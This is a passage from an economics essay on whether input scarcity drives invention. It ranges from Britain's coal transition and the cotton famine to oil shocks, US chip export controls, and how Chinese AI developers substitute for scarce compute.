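where $\alpha$ is energy's share of costs and $\beta$ is the share of machines. Above this threshold, an economy with plenty of wood can get stuck. Most spending goes on wood-fired goods, so inventors improve them, and buyers switch to them even more because the two kinds of goods replace each other so easily. The coal stays in the ground. But if wood is already expensive enough, the same ease of switching speeds up the move to coal. Britain in 1560 was in the second position, so a higher elasticity made it industrialise faster. Below the threshold every economy in the model industrialises eventually, but Britain does so later than it would at 4.

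### Whether coal output only followed demand

Clark and Jacks, in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, think coal mattered much less to Britain's growth. In their account, mine owners could always have produced more coal at about the same cost. Output rose because population and incomes grew, ironmasters learned to use coal, and taxes and transport costs fell. The real price of coal in London fell by almost half between the 1740s and the 1860s, while its cost near the pits rose moderately. They conclude that the expansion "could have occurred at any time before 1760".

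Their main evidence is the rent that mining companies paid to landowners for each ton of coal. They collected more than 200 leases from the north-east, and the rent averaged only about a tenth of the price at the pithead. A landowner could always leave his coal in the ground and lease it later. If a ton sells for $p$ and costs $c$ to mine, and the interest rate is $r$, he does better to wait when

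$$E(p_{\text{next year}}) - c \;\geq\; (1+r)(p - c)$$

where $E$ means the price he expects. Take a ton that sells for 5 shillings and costs 4.5 to mine, which leaves half a shilling for rent. At 4.5% interest, it pays to wait if he expects the price to rise by a little over a farthing, which is less than half a percent. A landowner who accepted such a low rent can hardly have expected coal to become much more expensive.

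Clark and Jacks also simulated a coalfield in which costs rose steeply as miners went deeper. Landowners would have refused rents below about 3.5 shillings a ton, or 42% of the price in Newcastle. Actual rents in the 1740s were around a tenth of that. Some owners even had to be paid to delay mining. A group of coal owners called the Grand Allies paid £300 a year to keep St Anthony's colliery, near the Tyne, closed from 1734 to 1776. Its owner would not have needed paying if he had expected his coal to become far more valuable.

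This is good evidence that coal was plentiful from the 1730s onwards, but weaker evidence for 1600. Miners could already use Newcomen's steam engine when the landowners signed these leases, and owners may have accepted low rents because they expected steam pumps to keep deep mining cheap.

Clark and Jacks estimate what coal was worth to Britain. Coal rents came to only 0.1% of national income in the 1740s and 0.2% in the 1860s. Bringing all of Britain's coal by sea from another country would have cost an extra 3.9% of GDP. If Europe had had no usable coal, replacing the coal burned in English homes in the 1860s would have taken about 25 million acres of woodland, nearly as much as all of England's farmland. The forests around the Baltic and in British North America could have supplied the wood, at about twice the cost of coal. This would have added costs of about 2% of GDP for homes and at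 least 4% for industry, although they think much of the iron industry would have moved abroad instead. They admit that the calculation becomes less reliable the further it departs from real conditions.

The two sides agree that miners could supply much more coal at a steady price, but disagree about whether expensive fuel would have slowed invention. Clark and Jacks add up what the existing economy would have paid for other fuels, and Pezzey and colleagues object that this leaves out any effect of scarcity on the rate of innovation. A one-off loss of 6% of GDP is modest, but if more expensive fuel had also cut growth by only 0.1 percentage points a year, output after a century would have been lower by almost another 10%.

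Clark and Jacks can reply strongly with the example of cotton. They estimate that productivity grew by 3.1% a year in cotton textiles and about 0.1% a year in coal mining, and fuel was a small part of the cost of cloth. Without the textile revolution, output per head would have been at least 23% lower in the 1860s. Pezzey and colleagues' model has no industry like cotton, whose main inventions had little to do with fuel. Energy makes up a quarter of costs in both of the model's sectors, while Clark and Jacks's figures suggest that coal consumption was worth around 6% of GDP.

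These shares measure different things at different dates, but the gap is large enough to matter. Using 6% in the threshold formula lowers the threshold from 3.81 to about 2.5, so economies with plenty of wood could get stuck even if the elasticity is lower. But fuel affects total output much less at 6% of costs than at 25%, so the consequences for income would be smaller.

### Land, population and firewood

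Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, whose study doesn't focus on fuel, find that much of the rise in output growth during the Industrial Revolution came from the falling importance of land in production, and less from faster productivity growth. For example, suppose land accounts for 40% of production and the population grows by 1% a year. Because the amount of land is fixed, output per head falls by about 0.4% a year unless productivity growth makes up for it. If land accounts for only 10%, the fall is about 0.1%, so the economy grows faster even with the same productivity growth.

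This fits the model of Pezzey and colleagues fairly well, because in the model workers move from a sector that depends on a fixed supply of wood to one that doesn't. Replacing firewood with coal also reduced the need for land, but so did other changes, such as the growth of trades that used little land. The finding therefore doesn't show that coal was responsible. It does suggest caution in treating faster growth as a sign of faster invention.

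Coal may itself have made wood scarce, and not only by leaving coppice owners without buyers. Ishida (2026), in *Conditions for coal dependence in preindustrial societies*, simulates another way this could have happened, using a grid of 441 cells of land, mostly forest or farms, with a single coalfield in the middle. Each resident farms one cell and uses surplus energy from food to fetch fuel and raise children. In the model, cutting wood never damages the forest, which disappears only when somebody clears it for farming. Until coal becomes available, residents have to leave enough forest standing to keep warm.

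Once coal arrives, people near the coalfield no longer need the woods, so their children clear them and plant crops. The population grows and needs more fuel, while the remaining woods are fewer and further away, so more people burn coal. In the basic version, coal ends up supplying nearly all the fuel even though technology never changes.

The result depends heavily on how much of the forest can become farmland. If only 80% can, coal ends up supplying a little under 80% of the fuel. At 60% its share drops to about 30%, and at 40% almost nobody uses it. The switch can also fail if mining takes too much energy. After farming, a resident has 0.23 units of energy left. If mining takes ten times the basic amount of energy, somebody who needs one unit of fuel uses 0.1 to mine it and at most about 0.05 to carry it ten cells to the edge of the grid, which is within the 0.23 available. Somebody who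 needs three units would use 0.3 on mining alone. Ishida finds that coal takes over completely when residents need one unit and almost disappears when they need three.

If this process was important in Britain, burning coal partly caused both population growth and expensive wood. Pezzey and colleagues use population growth as an outside input to their model, so they would be treating an effect as a cause. But Ishida's account applies only to a limited extent, because England's firewood supply was still growing when coal overtook it. The clearing of woods is a better explanation for some of the later dependence on coal than for the switch in Elizabethan London.

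### Evidence about what inventors wanted

Pezzey and colleagues show that relative scarcity could have been enough to turn invention towards coal, if the elasticity was well above 1 and the supply of coal could expand at a constant price. Their model assumes that every inventor responds to profit, so showing that scarcity did turn invention towards coal would take evidence about real inventors and the prices they faced.

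Otojanov, Fouquet and Granville (2022), in *Factor prices and induced technical change in the industrial revolution*, come closer to such evidence with British data from 1700 to 1914. They find that relative prices influenced technical change, but mainly by encouraging people to adopt labour-saving technology. They add that abundant energy helped to make this possible. This supports Allen's argument about high wages and cheap coal more than it supports Nef's. The data start too late to show what happened before 1700, when most of the switch from wood took place.

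The histories of particular inventions are similarly divided. The coal-burning house fits the theory well because London's builders worked on it after wood became expensive. Newcomen's engine fits poorly because it did not replace wood. Darby's work also fits poorly because his profits came mainly from his method of casting pots.

With somewhat more wood, Britain would probably have taken longer to develop houses suited to burning coal and would have had a smaller coal trade in 1700. Whether that would also have delayed the steam engine depends on how much of the demand for deep mines came from London. The mines that served London produced only about half of the country's coal.

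## What other shortages did to invention

Britain's change from wood to coal is a single case, so it cannot show whether shortages generally lead to invention. Some later shortages are easier to study because a war or a government cut the supply suddenly. Researchers could compare inventors or firms that lost an input with similar ones that did not, or compare the years before and after the cut.

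### American cotton in the 1860s

In 1860 British mills bought 77% of their raw cotton from the American South and 17% from India. After the Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the southern ports. British cotton output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or had their hours cut. Only India could supply large quantities instead, and its cotton was harder to use. The seeds were small and clung to the fibre, the saw gins designed for American cotton cut the fibres short, and middlemen added dirt and salt water to make the bales heavier.

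In *Necessity is the mother of invention* (2015, not the seminar abstract of the same name), the economist Walker Hanlon examined how inventors responded by sorting British patents for preparing and spinning fibre from 1855 to 1876 into 22 types of technology. Three types dealt with the problems of Indian cotton: gins, which separate seeds from fibre; openers and scutchers, which beat the compressed cotton loose; and the parts of carding machines that remove dirt. The other 19 types were the comparison group, since anything that affected textile invention in general should have affected them too.

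Before the war, the three types accounted for about 4–6% of these patents. Their share rose above 15% during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back to 6% by 1867. The numbers are fairly small, with 122 patent applications for gins, 195 for cotton openers and scutchers, and 53 for dirt removal over the whole 22 years. Hanlon estimated that the war about tripled patents in the three types relative to the others (a rise of 1.127 in the logarithm, and $e^{1.127}\approx 3.1$). To check that this was not chance, he repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible sets of three types, and almost no other set showed as large an effect. Fewer than a fifth of patents had owners who later paid £50 to keep them in force. The number of these patents rose at least as much, though that estimate is less certain.

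The new machines seem to have reduced waste. Hanlon calculated that mills wasted about 22% of the weight of Indian cotton in 1862, compared with 9.6% for other cotton. By 1866–68 the waste from Indian cotton had fallen to between 15.5% and 17.9%.

The effect on prices is more surprising. India's share of British cotton imports rose to 74% in 1862, which left at most 26% for America, so the ratio of Indian to American cotton rose almost thirteenfold or more. If the mills had kept the same machines, the price of Indian cotton relative to American should have changed by that factor raised to the power $-1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. An earlier estimate put $\sigma$ at about 2, while Hanlon's own, which is imprecise, is above 5.5. These two values give

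$$12.9^{-1/2}\approx 0.28 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 12.9^{-1/5.5}\approx 0.63$$

So the relative price of Indian cotton should have fallen by between a third and nearly three-quarters. It did fall until early 1862, but it began to recover that October, was back at its pre-war level in 1863, and stayed there or higher into the 1870s. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but the trade in them was too small to attract inventors, and their relative prices mostly stayed low.

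Hanlon's explanation is that better machines made Indian cotton more valuable to the mills. But the price began to recover before gin patents peaked. He answers that merchants could store cotton for up to a year and probably knew that better machines were coming. He also accepts that some of the invention may have come from what machine makers learned while building equipment for Indian cotton, rather than from expected profit.

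This is good evidence that a shortage can steer invention. As the theory of directed technical change predicts, inventors turned to machines suited to Indian cotton when the market for them grew. It is much weaker evidence that a shortage leaves an industry better off. The mills suffered a severe depression, and inventors largely lost interest in Indian cotton within two years of the war's end. By the late 1870s, the share of their cotton that British mills bought from India was about as small as it had been before the war.

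### Oil after 1973

British mills could replace American cotton with Indian cotton, but American businesses had no comparable substitute for energy when oil prices jumped in the 1970s. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) treated the US economy as one producer that combines fossil fuel with a bundle of capital and labour. They found that the elasticity of substitution between the two is very low from one year to the next. Their two main estimates in the 2019 version of the paper are 0.05 and 0.005. Even at 0.05, doubling the relative price of fuel makes producers cut their use of it relative to other inputs by only about 3%, so they spend nearly twice as much on it.

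They then calculated how efficiently the economy used fossil fuel in each year. With an elasticity this low, their measure is almost the same as output per unit of fuel. Efficiency grew by 0.1% a year between 1949 and 1973, or about 2% in total. Between 1973 and 2009 it grew by 2.54% a year, which multiplied it by about 2.5.

Output per unit of fuel can also rise without any invention, for instance if people spend more on haircuts and less on steel. Hassler and colleagues checked for this by looking at manufacturing alone and found a similar but less pronounced bend in the early 1970s. A shift within manufacturing towards goods that need less energy would still count as energy-saving technology, so the figure of 2.54% probably overstates what inventors achieved. As some independent support, Hassler and colleagues cite the economist David Popp's estimate, from US patents between 1970 and 1994,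 that a 10% rise in energy prices eventually raises the number of energy patents by about 3.5%.

As energy efficiency improved faster, the efficiency of capital and labour improved more slowly. Hassler and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between two uses of research. They estimate that, in the long run, giving up 0.1 percentage points of annual growth in the efficiency of capital and labour adds about 1.4 points to annual growth in energy efficiency. The net benefit is smaller than these figures suggest, because capital and labour make up more than nine-tenths of costs. In the model, fuel's share of income settles at about 7% in the long run. Without energy-saving invention, it would eventually approach 100%.

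Their model holds total research fixed, so it cannot show whether the oil shocks increased invention overall. It does suggest that when engineers turn to saving a scarce input, the economy may grow more slowly for years even though they succeed. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), by the same economists, models the whole world economy with this pattern of little substitution at first and much more later, and applies it to natural resources in general.

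In AI, the closest counterpart to saving oil is improving algorithmic efficiency. If chips resemble oil in the short run, a developer that loses access to some of its chips will at first lose nearly the same share of its work, and will recover only as researchers find ways to do more with the remaining chips.

### Chinese firms and American export controls

The United States has restricted sales to China mainly through rules on particular goods, whoever buys them, and rules on particular buyers. Suppliers need a licence to sell American technology to buyers on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Studies of these controls appear to reach opposite conclusions about their effect on invention.

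*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 rule that restricted exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 categories of goods, but officials dropped 18 of them after a review. The paper therefore compares Chinese firms that had imported restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, from 2000 to 2013. Relative to the second group, the first group's purchases of restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5% in value, and its purchases from the whole world fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the loss. The first group's spending on research and development rose by 49.1% and its patent applications by 41.3%. It also applied for more patents on subjects unrelated to the restricted goods.

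The comparison is sensible, but the choice of the 18 goods was not random, because officials considered how useful each was to the military and whether China could buy it elsewhere. When Liu and colleagues match firms on their earlier size, growth and research, the increase in patents remains, but the increase in R&D spending is no longer statistically significant.

They also compared 1,321 Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods with 677 suppliers of the dropped goods. Patents related to the restricted goods rose by 361% among the first group, but that is an increase of only about 0.07 patents per firm each year, from roughly one patent for every fifty firms to one for every eleven. The effect may also be exaggerated, because the tax records that link suppliers to customers begin in 2014, and the researchers had to assume that the same links existed earlier. A supplier that became good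 at making a restricted product after 2007 was more likely to have such customers by 2014.

*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) identified 182 firms on the Entity List in a world patent database, and compared those listed from 2013 to 2019 with unlisted Chinese firms in the same sector that had similar patent records. Listed firms applied for 9.9% fewer patents. The fall was 14.0% when patents were weighted by how often later ones cited them.

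Being put on the U.S. export control list also shrank firms. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used accounts from 2012 to 2024 to compare firms on the list with other public and private Chinese firms. Revenue fell by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, with no significant effect on solvency. The paper also cites four recent studies in which listing increased firms' innovation performance, R&D intensity or patenting, so studies of the same list disagree.

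R&D intensity usually means R&D spending divided by revenue. If a firm loses 58% of its revenue and spends the same amount on research, its R&D intensity rises to about 2.4 times its previous level, which makes it look much more innovative. Counting patents avoids this problem but treats a trivial patent like an important one. Citations help tell them apart, but Cao and colleagues could count them reliably only for patents filed in the United States, in Europe or through the international system. Listed firms have less reason to file there if they expect to sell less abroad, so part of the 14% fall may reflect where firms filed.

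### Firms that lost an input and firms that replaced it

More of the disagreement comes from which firms the researchers studied. The importers in Liu and colleagues' study lost certain goods. Listed firms could lose access to American technology in general, and many also lost research partners. Cao and colleagues found that the fall in patents came mainly from firms that had worked with American inventors before being listed. Among firms without such partners, patenting rose overall, mostly because more of them filed a patent in a given year.

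Both studies found gains among the firms that could supply what the sanctioned firms needed. Liu and colleagues found them among suppliers of the restricted goods. Cao and colleagues used citations between patents to trace which fields of technology depend on which. They found that patenting rose modestly in the fields that sanctioned fields draw on and fell in the fields that depend on sanctioned ones. A restriction can therefore reduce invention among the users of a technology and increase it among the domestic firms that hope to replace the foreign supplier. Neither study estimates the net effect on the whole country, and their method cannot do so, because their comparisons leave out anything that affected all Chinese firms equally.

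Chinese subsidies make both results harder to interpret. Cao and colleagues compare firms in the same sector and year, which removes the effect of support for a whole sector but not of special help for listed firms. If the government compensated listed firms, listing alone would have done more damage than the estimates suggest. Liu and colleagues are more likely to overstate the effect of the American rule, because extra support for industries that make restricted goods would look like part of that effect. Such support can be large. A study of Russian firms sanctioned after 2014, which both Liu and colleagues and Albertson and colleagues discuss, found that the targeted firms did better because the government subsidised them.

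Chinese firms could also buy from other countries. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission working paper, tracked monthly exports of 32 categories of chips, chipmaking equipment and materials from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024. It compared sales covered by American controls with sales of other products or to other countries. American chip exports to China fell by 21%, while the other economies' exports of chipmaking equipment there rose by an average of 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year. The increase was 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan, while Taiwan's exports fell.

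So the controls moved some of China's purchases to America's allies. Bonnet and colleagues note that China was spending heavily on its own chip industry in the same years, so some of the demand for equipment would have existed anyway. Part of the increase may also be temporary. CEPA points out that China stockpiled equipment during the months Washington needed to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt similar controls. Chinese chipmakers were therefore less short of equipment in this period than the American rules alone would suggest, and their progress is weaker evidence of what a real shortage would do.

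### When shortages led to invention

In each of these cases, inventors still had something workable to improve. Indian cotton was poor but plentiful, and American factories could waste less fuel. But patenting fell where a restriction removed a technology that others built on, as in fields that depended on China's sanctioned technologies.

How much inventors already knew also mattered. British machine makers had long made carding machines, and many improvements needed only a new part. During the war Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker in Bolton, took 53 orders to alter at least 1,085 existing carding machines. The firm had apparently never made a cotton gin before the war, and went through four designs in four years. In China, patents increased more after 2007 among firms that had already applied for some. Among firms on the Entity List, those in the top tenth of their industries by earlier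 patents lost less than the rest. Earlier spending on R&D made little difference in Liu and colleagues' study, so experience of producing patentable inventions may matter more than a research budget.

Inventors also need to expect that the market will last. By 1862 many people in the cotton trade thought that the end of slavery would make American cotton scarcer for a long time, and *The Economist* wrote that this might last "perhaps for ever". They were wrong, but the belief gave machine makers a reason to invest. Liu and colleagues cite the economist Réka Juhász's finding that Napoleon's blockade, which kept British goods out, led French firms to adopt mechanised cotton spinning. A similar effect may explain this, though the French were mostly adopting machines that already existed, which is easier than inventing them. These cases imply that chip controls which governments often loosen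 and tighten give a Chinese supplier less reason to invest than controls it expects to be permanent.

The responses took very different amounts of time. Other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose clearly about eight months after the American controls. Patents for modifying carding machines increased in the first year of the Civil War, while those for gins peaked in the third. The importers of goods restricted in 2007 were still patenting more six years later, and the US economy took decades to multiply its output per unit of fuel. All of these cases come from economies with many engineers, and researchers are more likely to study a shortage if it left patents to count. Responses elsewhere may well be slower. A chip shortage of two or three years would probably give developers time to switch suppliers and adapt existing equipment, but not to replace a whole class of machine.

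## What can stand in for scarce AI chips

An AI developer that can't buy enough advanced chips can write more efficient algorithms, use larger numbers of weaker chips, rent chips in another country, or train its model on the outputs of a better one. Chinese developers have tried all of these, so most of the evidence comes from them. How long they will need these substitutes depends on why chips are scarce.

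### The shortage in late 2026

Shipments of AI chips are limited by whichever is scarcest of processors, stacked memory and packaging. Suppose manufacturers have enough processors for 100 chips in a month, packaging for 80 and memory for 60. They can ship 60. If memory makers then raise their output by half, shipments rise by only a third, because there is packaging for only 80. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors in 2025 that the company was trying to double its advanced packaging capacity that year, but this has not been enough to end the shortage.

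The shortage has reached ordinary shoppers through memory. Manufacturers use the same silicon wafers to make memory for phones and the stacked memory used with AI chips, and the American manufacturer Micron has said that stacked memory takes about three times as much wafer per bit. A factory that moves a tenth of its wafers to stacked memory therefore loses 10% of its ordinary output and gains only about 3% in stacked memory. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, December 2026) reports estimates by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026, and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall about 14%.

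On those figures, buyers spend about 11% more on phones and get 14% fewer, which implies an elasticity of demand of about 0.6. This estimate is rough because part of the rise in the average price comes from cheap models disappearing. But phone buyers evidently have no good replacement for memory, much as the villagers had none for the firewood they lost to an ironmaster's coppice.

Chinese developers face this queue and a legal obstacle. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, so a Chinese cloud company can't legally get more of them just by paying more or ordering earlier, as an American one can. New factories should eventually ease the general shortage, but they won't help a company that isn't allowed to buy their chips. Export controls probably reduce that shortage slightly, because the chips that Chinese companies can't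 buy go to other customers.

### DeepSeek's cheap training run

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia designed the H800 for China after the 2022 export rules, and the United States stopped its sale there in October 2023. The H800 does AI calculations about as fast as the unrestricted H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips less than half as fast. Slow links can hold up a large training run because its chips constantly pass intermediate results to each other and sit idle while they wait for data.

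To deal with this, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15%, to manage traffic between chips, according to V3's technical report. They also used a "mixture of experts" design, which divides a model into parts and runs only a few at a time. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any given word. Researchers elsewhere had invented that design years before. The work on traffic between chips looks more like a direct response to the export controls, since a developer with H100s would have had less reason to do it.

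DeepSeek's engineers put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. That is about eight weeks on 2,048 chips. They said the figure left out earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and, because it assumes the chips were rented, the price of buying them. If an H800 cost $30,000, buying 2,048 of them would have cost about $61 million, eleven times the published figure. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that R1, the reasoning model that followed in January 2025, cost $294,000 to train. That covers only the extra training on top of V3, which had itself cost nineteen times as much.

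Someone who already knew the method could have repeated the last step of making V3 for about $6 million, but DeepSeek also had to pay to develop the method.

DeepSeek's V3 was not obviously ahead of trend either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. In all three, the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and favours export controls, argued in January 2025 that V3 was about what this trend would predict. If he is right, DeepSeek is weak evidence for Villasenor's claim that scarcity fosters innovation.

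### Weaker chips in larger numbers

In 2025 the Chinese company Huawei began selling a system that links 384 of its Ascend AI chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it did about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's 72-chip system and drew nearly four times as much power. By those estimates, each Huawei chip did a bit under a third of the work of an Nvidia chip, and the Huawei system used more than twice as much electricity for the same work.

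This is a workable substitute where electricity is plentiful, as it is in China. It resembles running a Newcomen engine at a coal mine, where wasting coal hardly mattered. But the buyer still needs three chips for every one he can't get, and Chinese factories struggle to make that many without the most advanced chipmaking machines, which they are not allowed to buy. SemiAnalysis also reported that Huawei had stockpiled memory from Samsung, the South Korean manufacturer, before Washington restricted sales of it, so Huawei's replacement for foreign chips still relied partly on foreign memory.

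Software is another obstacle, because most AI developers have written theirs for Nvidia's chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training while using Huawei's to answer users' questions. Weaker chips can handle answering questions more easily than training, because fewer chips have to work closely together.

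Domestic chips had not ended the shortage a year later. The Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers within days, because demand had nearly reached the capacity of its chips. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, also reports that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. Clever training can't help much here, because Moonshot has to run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters for every new customer.

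### Rented chips and borrowed answers

Chinese developers got compute that they could not import by training models over the internet on chips in foreign data centres, such as those in Malaysia. This was another way of reaching Nvidia's chips more than a substitute for them, rather as Britain, in Brinley Thomas's account, met its first timber shortage with imports from the Baltic.

American officials have now moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026), describes a rule that took effect on November 19. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. In *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published that month, the Business Times cited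 unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely.

What the forecast implies about substitutes depends on how much of Moonshot's compute is abroad. If half is abroad, a doubling means that progress would slow in proportion to the lost chips and nothing would make up for them. If nine-tenths is abroad, better algorithms and domestic chips would be making up for most of the loss. The forecast may also be wrong, and Moonshot has reason to make the rule look damaging.

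The remaining route is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek did this openly with its own models, using about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to improve much smaller ones. This saves compute because the smaller models only had to imitate the successful reasoning that R1 had found through a great many attempts. Developers can also distil a rival's model if they can put enough questions to it. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reports allegations that Moonshot improperly extracted capabilities from American models while developing K3, and that it used export-controlled Nvidia hardware.

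If those allegations are true, K3 is poor evidence that Chinese engineers can do without American compute, because they would have used the results of that compute. Distillation also works best for a developer that is behind, since someone must first use chips to train the better model.

Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones in late 2026. The research institute Epoch AI calculated in January that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. The gap can look much smaller on particular tests. About five weeks after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, K3 beat it on some benchmarks, including one that ranks models on how well they write the visible parts of websites.

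Moonshot's slower schedule would widen the gap with American models even if each new model came as close to them as K3 did. If a company releases a major model every six months, its latest one is three months old on average. With one release a year, the average age is six months. So users would be about three months further behind, and more if training on fewer chips made the models worse.

### Whether ideas can replace compute

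Still, a lag of some months is small for companies that have been short of the best chips for four years. One explanation is that developing good ideas doesn't take many chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested this on 36 improvements used in pretraining DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each improvement, he estimated how much compute the experiments in the original research paper had used.

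Many of the 36 algorithmic improvements Barnett studied had used very little compute. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, using only models trained on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the improvements needed almost no computation, because they did the same arithmetic in a more efficient order and nobody had to train a model to check the result. Barnett found that about half of the 36 would still have been possible if no researcher could have used more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or owned more than eight H100 chips. He concluded that export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

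His estimates leave out failed experiments, which researchers rarely publish, and whatever the leading companies keep secret. They also often leave out the larger tests that show whether an idea still works in a big model. Half of the improvements may not account for half of the progress, because later ideas build on earlier ones. On the other hand, Barnett points out that researchers short of chips would run smaller experiments and stop bad ones sooner.

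However, new improvements are getting harder to develop without many chips. Excluding those that needed almost no compute, the compute used to develop an improvement has grown about 2.5-fold a year. The compute that a dollar buys has grown only 1.3-fold a year, so the dollar cost of developing an improvement has nearly doubled each year. Barnett projects that the typical improvement in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which is still only about half of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3.

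Researchers may need few chips to develop an idea but many to benefit from it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given performance 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. The combined gain was 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, well below the usual estimates of about threefold. Patel and Han suggest that the main value of better designs was to make larger training runs possible, since models that train well on a few chips can become unstable or run out of memory on thousands. Small experiments would miss most of this benefit. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* similarly reports that efficiency gains from new algorithms grow as models use more compute.

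On this evidence, algorithms replace some chips and make others more valuable, so an American company with ten times the compute of a Chinese developer may gain more from the developer's published method than the developer does.

Economists would ask how high the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is. Researchers at Epoch AI and Forethought argued about this in 2025 as part of a larger dispute over whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress without more chips. Epoch AI's researchers pointed out that AI research needs experiments, which need compute, and that a well-known estimate of the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing is only 0.7. Tom Davidson replied for Forethought in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

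He used the constant-elasticity formula, with equal weights on labour and compute. If compute stays fixed and research labour grows without limit, the speed of progress can rise at most by a factor of

$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

as long as $\sigma$ is below 1. At 0.7 that is about five.

The same formula can show how much labour would make up for lost chips. Set today's labour, compute and speed of progress all to 1, and cut compute to a fraction $K$. With $\rho = 1-1/\sigma$ as before, the labour needed to keep up the old speed is

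$$L = \left(2-K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

for any $\sigma$ below 1, provided that $K^{\rho}$ is less than 2. If it is not, no amount of labour is enough.

| Elasticity | Greatest speed-up from unlimited labour | Labour needed after losing half of compute | Labour needed after losing nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 2 times as much | 10 times as much |
| 0.83 | 32-fold | 2.2 times as much | 81 times as much |
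| 0.71 | 5.7-fold | 2.6 times as much | No amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

For a moderate shortage the exact elasticity hardly matters, so long as it is above about 0.7. For a severe one it decides everything.

Davidson thinks that the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research lies between 0.83 and 1. The manufacturing estimates come from small changes in the ratio of labour to capital, and long-run estimates tend to be higher. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips allows more of them. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer experiments at close to full size than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. Davidson calls the work rough, and allows that a sceptic could accept a low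 ceiling on what extra labour can achieve with fixed compute.

A chip shortage complicates Davidson's argument because the labour in it is mostly AI labour, and AI systems run on chips. A company that loses half of its compute also loses much of its ability to run AI researchers, so it would have to get the extra labour from people.

Evidence from the companies themselves has begun to appear. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of AI progress, even though compute has not grown any faster. He takes this to rule out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later. In the table, a doubling contradicts only elasticities below about 0.5. He was responding to a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, apparently its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration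 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the figure. The figure also comes from one of the companies with the most compute, so it is weak evidence about a company that has lost its supply.

### The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

A second piece of evidence is the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which the company's chief scientist published in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The loss measures how well a model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over a large amount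 of text. A probability of 0.5 for the right word gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.6 gives 0.51. OpenAI tested its models on code from its own software.

In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means perplexity ($e$ raised to the power of the loss) used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as compute grows, would have suggested a slowdown.

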